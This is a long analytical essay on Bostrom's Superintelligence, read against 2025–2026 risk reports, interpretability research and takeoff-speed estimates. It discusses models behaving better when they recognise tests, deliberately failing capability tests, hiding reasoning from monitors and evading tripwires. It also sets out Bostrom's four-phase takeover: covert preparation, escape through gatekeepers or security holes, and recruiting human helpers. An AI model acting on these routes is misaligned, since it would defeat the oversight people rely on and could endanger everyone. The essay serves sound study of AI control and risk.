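Researchers have found that some current models behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on it, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model recognising that it was being tested.

That supports the premise that an AI can tell when it is being tested, but it doesn't establish that the model has a hidden goal or a plan for after its release. Training may simply have taught it to behave best in certain kinds of situation. The difference hardly matters to the engineers reading the results, because under Bayes' rule the weight of a passed test depends only on how often each kind of system passes. It matters a great deal for what happens next, because a model with a habit of behaving better in tests may behave somewhat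 worse in use, but the habit gives it no reason to seize power.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

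Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Misalignment here means conduct or goals at odds with what the developers intended. Four arguments support the rating: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of how they behave. No single argument supports a rating stronger than "unlikely".

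The stronger conclusion therefore depends on combining the arguments, which is reasonable only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Two of them look vulnerable together. If both the earlier and current models recognised tests and behaved accordingly, Anthropic's experience with the earlier models and its assessment of the current ones would be misleading in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The argument from the training process is different because it doesn't rest mainly on how a finished model behaves when people examine it.

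In October 2026 METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

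Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

METR's reason for calling the risk low fits the first half of Bostrom's story, in which a system is safe because it is weak. That reason stops applying as systems become more capable, and a long record of good behaviour can't replace it, so a more capable model will need a new argument. The reason also depends on measuring capability correctly, which Bostrom's AI would try to prevent by failing tests on purpose. Deliberate failure isn't much of a worry in a system that plainly struggles with long plans, but it becomes more serious with each generation.

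### Tripwires for behaviour and for content

The tripwires Bostrom discusses (pp. 137–138) may run without the system's knowledge. Some measure its ability, to warn of unexpectedly fast progress. Others monitor its behaviour or the content of its internal processes.

A project could set a behaviour tripwire by installing a network socket that appears to lead to the internet but is connected to the off switch. A friendly AI told to leave the socket alone has no reason to touch it, while one trying to escape might use it. But an AI that suspects a trap will also leave it alone, so an untouched socket is no better evidence of friendliness than any other passed test.

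A content tripwire searches for something the AI has reason to hide, such as a plan to mislead its testers. To pass, a deceptive AI must hide its thinking as well as control its actions. A content tripwire may therefore be the further check that the Bayesian example showed was needed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a present-day counterpart of both kinds. Monitors examine an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, and trigger automatic safeguards or a human review when they find something worrying. They mostly look for more ordinary problems than a treacherous turn, such as mistakes and unauthorised actions. The institute warns that many of the methods are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

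### Reading what a model doesn't write down

The easiest way to check the content of a language model's thinking is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only for thinking that the model writes down. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding involves deception, but both models leave less for a monitor to read.

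Researchers can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. One tool is a probe, a small program that learns from examples to recognise a particular pattern in those numbers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it while the model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Researchers also have plenty of examples of cheating to train a probe on, but none of a superintelligence planning a treacherous turn.

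*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. The method trains two copies of a model together. One copy receives an activation from the original model and describes it in ordinary words. The other receives only the description and is trained to reconstruct the activation from it. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what was in the activation.

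Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model took its situation to be a test but didn't mention this, and confirmed them by other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could use the method did better than those that couldn't.

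However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. It could in principle lead the two copies to use wording that helps one of them reconstruct the numbers but misleads a human reader. The researchers' checks suggest that the descriptions are informative, but do not guarantee that they would reveal a well-hidden plan.

In an update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and that it now concentrates on research that should help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production, but the team doesn't consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

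On page 117, Bostrom says that a smart enough AI would realise that people might be inspecting its mind and would adjust its thinking accordingly. Whether it could do so is an empirical question that is hard to study. Researchers can measure how often a monitor catches models that they have deliberately made deceptive, but nobody knows whether a model that had become deceptive by itself would be as easy to catch. The "quarter of deceivers" in the earlier calculation therefore remains a guess. Keeping the monitors secret might help, but developers want to publish their methods so that outsiders can criticise them, and later models may learn about the monitors from what they publish.

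### After the alarm

Bostrom warns that a tripwire's usefulness depends on how the project reacts when it goes off. Suppose a tripwire catches a deceptive system nine times in ten. If the engineers treat every alarm as a glitch and restart the system unchanged, the chance that it evades the tripwire at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A hasty repair may be worse than none, because if it removes the sign that set off the alarm without changing the system's goal, the tripwire may never go off again.

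Engineers may have good reason to expect an alarm to be a glitch. A monitor might check a million runs, ten of which involve real deception. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest run in a thousand, the staff receive nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. They may investigate a hundred false alarms before they reach a real one.

A more accurate monitor would help most, but a project can also decide before the first alarm how it will respond, while nobody is impatient to restart the system. It can set what would count as explaining an alarm and how many unexplained alarms would end work on a design. It should also give the authority to keep the system off to someone who has no deadline to meet.

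## Failures of foresight when capability rises quickly

An AI can become dangerous as it gets more capable even if it has no hidden plans for a search to find. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well, is pleasant to deal with and earns money. Each improvement in the AI makes the sponsor happier, until the AI becomes intelligent enough to realise that it could achieve its goal better by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

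The electrodes are another perverse instantiation, but this time the designers had plenty of genuine evidence that the goal was working. An example with invented numbers shows how that evidence could mislead them. Suppose the AI expects good work to make the sponsor 85% as happy as possible and working electrodes to make the sponsor 100% happy, while a failed attempt would end in shutdown and achieve nothing. The AI then prefers good work as long as its chance of succeeding with the electrodes is below 85%. That chance could climb from 10% to 84% over several years without changing anything the AI does, but at 86% the AI switches to the electrodes.

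Bostrom adds that an AI that thought of the electrodes too early might hide the idea until nobody could stop it, as in the treacherous turn. A system that improves fast enough may never need to hide it, because between one test and the next it could go from not having thought of electrodes to being able to implant them.

### What a good safety record predicts

In Bostrom's story of the industry that learns "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", people make this mistake about a series of systems. By the time they test a seed AI, an early system that can improve its own intelligence, their confidence is based on decades of real data.

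The safety records of driverless vehicles cover accidents caused by incompetence, such as a truck misjudging a bend, which a smarter system would avoid. In Bostrom's example, an AI meant to make its sponsor happy becomes capable enough to do so by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Because this failure comes from competence, safe journeys are not evidence against it, however many there are.

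If 30,000 independent trials produce no failures, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below three in 30,000, or one in 10,000. But the rule applies only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. A successor AI that can find options its predecessor couldn't is a different system, so the predecessor's record puts no such limit on its failure rate.

The record still has some value. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, and engineers test each one before they build the next, the first system to attempt something seriously harmful will probably do it badly, and people might well notice the failed attempt. How far anyone can trust the record therefore depends on how much capability rises between rounds of tests.

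### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Governments could write and revise laws during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have only the precautions they had already set up.

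Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that the definition is vague about where the transition starts and ends. Cotra would rather measure AI's effect on the outside world, for example by how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year.

Bostrom models the speed of a takeoff with one equation:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

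Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain in intelligence requires. The rate at which the system's intelligence grows is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

After the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so *O* grows with *I*. In the simplest case it supplies all the effort, and *O* equals *I* in suitable units. If *R* is constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*. Because *I* grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, as savings do with compound interest. If *I*₀ is the starting value, then *I* = *I*₀ × e^(*t*/*R*), and *I* doubles each time *t* increases by about 0.69 × *R*.

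If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, so that *R* = 12/*I* with time in months, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/12. Then 1/*I* falls by 1/12 every month. If *I* starts at 1, then 1/*I* = 1 − *t*/12, and so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/12). At month twelve, 1/*I* reaches zero and *I* would have to be infinite. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then, but we can't tell from the equation when that happens.

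With constant recalcitrance, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the system is also twice as smart and supplies effort twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. When recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, each doubling takes the same effort as the one before, so it takes half the time. If each doubling took more than twice the effort of the one before, growth would slow down.

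### Two systems that look alike at month six

Two hypothetical systems both start with a capability of 1. One has constant recalcitrance and doubles every six months, while the other follows 1/(1 − *t*/12).

| Month | Doubles every six months | Follows 1/(1 − *t*/12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 4.0 | No finite value |

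A project that tests its system every three months could hardly tell during the first half-year whether the system's growth was steady or explosive. The explosive system is slightly behind the steady one at month three and level with it at month six. Its growth rises from 33% in the first quarter to 50% in the second, but if each test can be off by 10% either way, nobody could distinguish that from a steady 41% per quarter.

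The difference is plain at month nine, and three months remain. The system's next doubling takes six weeks, the one after that about three weeks, and the third 11 days, so the test at month twelve comes too late. The tests also wouldn't reveal what the system was going to do with its abilities.

Even this assumes a scale on which 2 means twice as intelligent as 1. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. The choice of scale can hide an explosion. If the project reported the percentage of correct answers on an exam, and the share of wrong answers were 1/*I*, the steady system would score 0%, 29%, 50%, 65% and 75% in its five quarterly tests, and its progress would seem to be slowing. The explosive one would score 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% and approach 100% at month twelve, so its chart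 would be a straight line.

### Pausing at a limit

An ability tripwire (p. 137) stops or pauses a system when a test shows that it has become more capable than the project is ready for. It works better if full reviews are triggered by improvement rather than by date. Suppose a quick automatic test runs all the time, and development pauses for a review whenever the score has risen by 20% since the last one. Either of the two systems would then pause seven times as its score rose from 1 to 4. The explosive system's reviews would come closer together as it improved, because its score would take half a month of development to rise from 4 to 4.8, but only about four days to rise from 16 to 19.2.

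A reader of *Superintelligence 13* proposed building something similar into the goal, so that the AI would halt once it was 99.95% sure it had improved its objective by 1%, and the programmers could then see where it was heading. But that rule relies on the AI's own estimate of its progress, and in the sponsor example the AI's measure of success is what goes wrong.

Pausing also delays the project. If each of the seven reviews takes four weeks, they add more than six months, and a rival that skips them reaches the same capability first.

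Companies and governments have started to set limits of this kind but are struggling to decide what to measure. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 stayed below that number, including some of the most capable. Anthropic had suggested in June that lawmakers lower the limit to 10^25 operations. A lower limit would help for a while, but better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

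OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to cross a given limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

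A tripwire that measured only loss would have missed the gains in capability shown by figures from Kaplan's article, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's combined index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149.

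An index like AECI avoids some of this by combining many tests. Its method, explained in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, places models and tests on one scale of difficulty, so a model can get a score without taking every test. New tests can replace those that have become too easy, but good ones are getting harder to write. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

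Anthropic already has an early warning threshold that serves as an ability tripwire for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. The delay seems to have done no harm because the risk was low, but a delay of that length after month nine would have lasted beyond the end of the explosive example.

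### Useless or dangerous

A project can also stunt the system by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or keeping information from it. Bostrom objects (pp. 135–136) that a heavily stunted AI is just more unintelligent software, while a lightly stunted one may be smart enough to work out how to improve itself.

There may be a level in between that is both useful and safe, but the project has to stop there. Suppose a system becomes useful at 3 on the invented scale and dangerous at 5, and the engineers aim for 4. If their measurements can be wrong by 30%, the true level is anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2, so the system could be too weak to be useful or strong enough to be dangerous. Speed makes this harder. The system that doubles every six months takes 4.4 months to get from 3 to 5, and the explosive one takes 1.6. A project that wants its AI to do AI research may have no level that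 is both useful and safe, because the useful ability is also the dangerous one.

One reader of *Superintelligence 13* proposed stunting an AI by keeping it ignorant of computers, chip design, genetics and weapons. The reader argued that it would still make an excellent household robot, and that if it escaped, it would have to spend weeks learning to hack. Another reader replied that analysing structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI might reinvent programming. The proposal seems reasonable for a robot that only does housework, but it fits badly with language models because they get their general ability from reading about nearly everything.

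Keeping information from a superintelligence also requires the designers to foresee what it could infer from the information it still has. Suppose they delete every mention of where the project is based but leave in a log of when the staff type. Even a person could estimate the time zone from the working hours, and could conclude that the staff are probably American if nobody types on July 4 or the fourth Thursday of November. The system can also study its own code, where variable names and comments reveal the designers' language and some of their ideas about minds.

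A small amount of data can, in principle, reveal a lot. In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, which *Superintelligence 13* recommends, people work out the physics of another universe from very little data. Only 33 yes-or-no facts are needed to pick out one person among eight billion, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, but the facts have to be about that person. No intelligence could extract a gatekeeper's name from a list of prime numbers. Bostrom's argument is a strong warning against assuming that a system lacks information because nobody gave it that information, but a much weaker reason to think that the system could deduce any fact at all.

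### Why takeoff might be slow

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall sharply if one last insight completed a design that was otherwise ready. A human-level AI could also quickly read the whole internet, or become faster when its owners bought more hardware. Its success would attract money and researchers, and past the crossover point the AI would also work to improve itself.

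*Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and doesn't accept it. A commenter on the guide asks why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet before it reached human level. As the commenter predicted, developers trained language models on a large share of the public internet long before the models could do expert work, so that jump in capability came early. Hardware is similar, since companies now spend what they can on it at every stage.

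Attention and money may not speed up technical progress much either. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, greatly increased their spending on renewable energy research around 1980, but *Superintelligence 6* finds surprisingly little sign of this in measures of technical progress, some of which follow an almost straight line.

The crossover point may also be further away than it sounds, because a product substantially speeds up its own improvement only when it does most of its maker's work. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

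In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of components on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining that pace in the 2010s took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that self-improvement would run into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance, for instance at chess.

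The eighteenfold increase in effort for chips, spread over about 20 doublings, means that each doubling took some 15% more effort than the last. By the earlier reasoning, growth that feeds on itself starts to slow only when each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the last. If chips had designed their successors without any other help, these diminishing returns would not have stopped an explosion, though the need for factories might have. Thorstad's case therefore seems to depend more on bottlenecks than on ideas getting harder to find.

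Kevin Kelly also expects bottlenecks, because faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. A simple calculation supports this. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would finish ten times as fast, however capable the AI was. At 99% it would finish a hundred times as fast, so the speedup depends on how small the human share can get.

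The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the work left to people will fall close to zero. He expects people to hand AI any task they can specify and to keep the necessary work between those tasks, which is hard to write down. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, but they ship only moderately faster.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

For a system in a box, the most important version of the dispute is about software, because the system can't buy chips or build factories but may be able to improve its own code. Researchers call runaway self-improvement with fixed computing power a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from a research organisation that studies such scenarios, describes it as faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new hardware.

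Better software has already been a large part of AI progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) put the fall at about sixfold a year. Kaplan says the Claude models of 2026 needed so little computing power because algorithms had improved rapidly.

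The same Forethought analysis suggests how fast optimisation power might grow. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI research effort equalled human effort, it would far exceed human effort within months. The analysis concludes that a century of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

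More research effort produces an intelligence explosion only if its returns don't diminish too quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, measures these returns with *r*, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a simple model where AI does all the research, *r* = 1 corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress fizzles out.

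Estimates of *r* from company data may be too high, because some algorithms help more when a training run is larger. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient, and a system with fixed hardware would get the smaller gain. Davidson thinks this correction is too small to rule out an explosion, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

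In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran many simulations with different assumptions, and an intelligence explosion happened in 49% of them. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast efficiency improves in the leading models. This figure of 49% mostly reflects ignorance, but it is too high for anyone designing a container to assume that capability will rise slowly.

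*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

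Few people foresaw the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These are some of the best-informed forecasters in the field, and they were wrong about a quantity they were watching closely, even though nobody had deceived them.

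OpenAI's data show an even sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models, a standard form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier trend would have expected a year's improvement at the new rate to take about seven years.

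The causes of these breaks are much less certain. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated. Another user, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling came a year later and looks much the same. If both users are right, each company got a single boost from human ideas, and there is no feedback loop to extrapolate.

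Growth in computing power is another possible explanation for the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. In this model, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy more compute for them, and that AI's share of the acceleration is below half once this is taken into account.

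That would help containment, because a project controls how much compute a boxed system gets. It also fits the company's figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic's engineers reportedly ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but if METR is right, its models are improving only about twice as fast as before. The two comparisons cover different periods, but something other than writing code seems to be limiting how fast the models improve.

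Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration of AI R&D, but Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed, so outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

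None of this points to a takeoff in minutes or days. Large training runs take months, and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) treats training time as a possible separate bottleneck. In the explosive example, each doubling takes less than three months from month nine onwards, so a system that had to train a successor for each doubling would fall behind that pace. A system that could improve itself by small edits would avoid this delay, but today's models don't improve that way.

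A moderate takeoff, over months or years, is a serious possibility, and even that would be hard to manage because people would not think faster just because their machines did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Regulators and the engineers reviewing a paused system would both be working under that time pressure.

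Narayanan therefore regards the human bottleneck as a good thing. In his view, people don't have to check every task as long as they are involved at enough points to keep control of the whole. He would regulate the closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, ahead of any threshold for computing power. Such a rule would not require predicting how fast capability will rise, though a company in a race would have a strong reason to get around it.

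## What happens after an escape: Bostrom's four-phase takeover

An AI that has escaped its box is still a program running on somebody's computers. It can't yet build new computers, keep the existing ones powered or stop people from switching them off. In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a four-phase scenario for how it could go on to take control of the world.

### Six superpowers

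Bostrom doesn't think a single score would be much use for judging what a superintelligence could do. If somebody showed that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what followed from it. He instead lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and calls great skill at any of them a superpower (p. 94).

| Superpower | Use in escaping | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Acquiring skills the AI still lacks | The same |
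| Strategizing | Choosing the moment and hiding the intention | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Persuading gatekeepers | Recruiting people, swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Exploiting security holes in the container | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Little | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation |
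| Economic productivity | Little | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Only social manipulation and hacking open the box directly. An AI that had neither could use intelligence amplification to develop them.

Bostrom uses "superpower" as a relative term. On page 104 he explains that an AI has the economic productivity superpower, for example, only if it substantially outperforms the rest of civilisation combined, so two agents can never hold the same superpower at once. Getting past one guard or exploiting one software fault takes far less ability. An AI could therefore escape long before it could take over anything, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In Bostrom's story, the AI escapes only after becoming superintelligent.

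### The four phases

In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a seed AI that can improve itself but still depends on them for most of the work. It needs only the channel its programmers use to edit and run it. They can change its goal or abandon the project, and it cannot stop them. Intervening is easiest in this phase, but the programmers have little visible reason to do it.

Recursive self-improvement starts when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. The AI needs access to its own code and enough hardware to run the new versions, and it could have both inside a sealed room. People can still pause it or withhold computing power if their tests show what is happening.

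Brian Clegg doubts that this phase would start. In his review of Bostrom, he suspects that none of the million most intelligent people on Earth could design an ultra-powerful computer at the component level, so a superintelligence might not be able to either. But teams, not individuals, design modern chips, and an AI that can run many copies of itself is more like a team than like one clever person. It could also begin by improving its software, which needs no new components.

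During covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan and hides its abilities and aims. If it is on an isolated computer, it breaks out in this phase, first through a gatekeeper or a security hole and then through the internet. People who notice while it runs in only a few places can still stop it by switching those off. Every new copy, bank account and helper makes it harder to stop but also gives investigators something to find.

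Bostrom assumes that the AI won't choose a plan so bad that people today could see it was bound to fail. This is reasonable for a superintelligence, and it rules out the plots of many films in which the humans win. It also means that the AI in his scenario avoids obvious mistakes by assumption.

Overt implementation begins once the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might start with a sudden strike against humanity and any machines that could oppose it. Bostrom also mentions slower methods, such as hijacking politics or manipulating financial markets. If the AI were sure that nobody could interfere, it might not attack people, but they would still die because it was covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within weeks. In this phase the AI acts through physical means such as factories, robots and weapons. People have a chance to intervene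 only if it has overestimated its strength.

### Networks, money and one pair of hands

Most of what the AI needs for the third phase is available online. More computing power lets it run more copies and think faster. It can earn money through lawful work or get it by fraud, then use it to buy hardware and hire people who never meet their employer. It could also take control of robots or automated laboratories directly.

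Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, expects a similar progression. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says AI agents have already grabbed internet access and might take energy or computing power next. In the worst case, he says, agents could recruit people who trust them and have those people let them out or copy them. He thinks AI hasn't reached that stage but is heading towards it.

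Money is a less secure form of power than it seems, because an AI's bank balance is worth something only while other people honour it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they tolerated that. The AI would therefore have to spend the money on something more secure before anyone found out who owned it.

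Bostrom thinks the AI would need very little physical help. "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," he writes on page 99, and a single compliant accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert phase. An ordinary screen could be the AI's only means of acting on the world, as long as someone followed the instructions on it. The helper would make a simple tool, which would help make a better one, and so on until the AI had machines of its own.

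In Yudkowsky's example, an AI sends orders to commercial laboratories and gets a person who doesn't understand the purpose to do the remaining work. Nobody involved has to want the outcome or know about it. Bostrom observes that finding a gullible person online and persuading them to follow simple instructions takes no more than human skill.

An AI could plausibly find a human helper, but one helper is enough only if there is a short path from what one person can do with ordinary equipment to machines that can maintain and reproduce themselves. Living cells show that physics allows tiny machines to copy themselves from common materials, but nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could design a useful one without years of failed experiments. If there is no short path, the AI has to rely on the existing economy. A modern chip factory depends on a huge network of suppliers, so an AI that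 needed new chips would need most of the people in that network to stay alive, keep working and suspect nothing for years.

Defenders can also put safeguards at the intermediaries. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on their book's website, that governments could require every DNA synthesis laboratory to check that it isn't making anything known to be dangerous. They also mention a great effort to improve the internet's security, so that AIs would have fewer places to hide code. A list of known dangers wouldn't include a new one, though, so the laboratory checks would work better against a human criminal or a weaker AI than against the one in Bostrom's story.

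### Does a better planner make the story stronger?

Bostrom warns readers not to dwell on the details of any scenario. A superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any person can, so a scenario can at best give a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the AI could achieve its goals (p. 99).

This is right if the story would work, because a better planner could always copy the plan and do at least as well. But a plan with a step that might be impossible doesn't establish any lower bound, and getting from one helper to a self-sufficient industry might be impossible.

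If a takeover plan has five steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of success, and a critic can fairly call it unlikely. Bostrom can reply that the AI isn't limited to that plan. If it could choose among 100 plans, each with an independent 3% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

However, the plans probably aren't independent. Suppose they all require secretly building machines that don't need human suppliers, and there is only a 10% chance that anyone could do this. Then the chance that any of the plans succeeds can't exceed 10%, however many there are. Looking for steps that every plan shares is therefore more useful than arguing about one story, and people can study some of those steps without a superintelligence to test.

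Bostrom's warning is a good reply to someone who finds a flaw in one scenario and concludes that the problem is solved. But it adds no evidence that any scenario would succeed, and it makes the claim harder to test, because showing that a particular scenario fails can't count against it. People can confidently predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the moves because they have records of many games, but there are no records of a superintelligence competing against a civilisation.

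The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a related complaint in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He accepts that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments have some logical foundation, but thinks the two men often treat arguments about how bad the worst case would be as if they showed it was likely. Goertzel was himself trying to build human-level AI, and he agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence would probably follow it within years.

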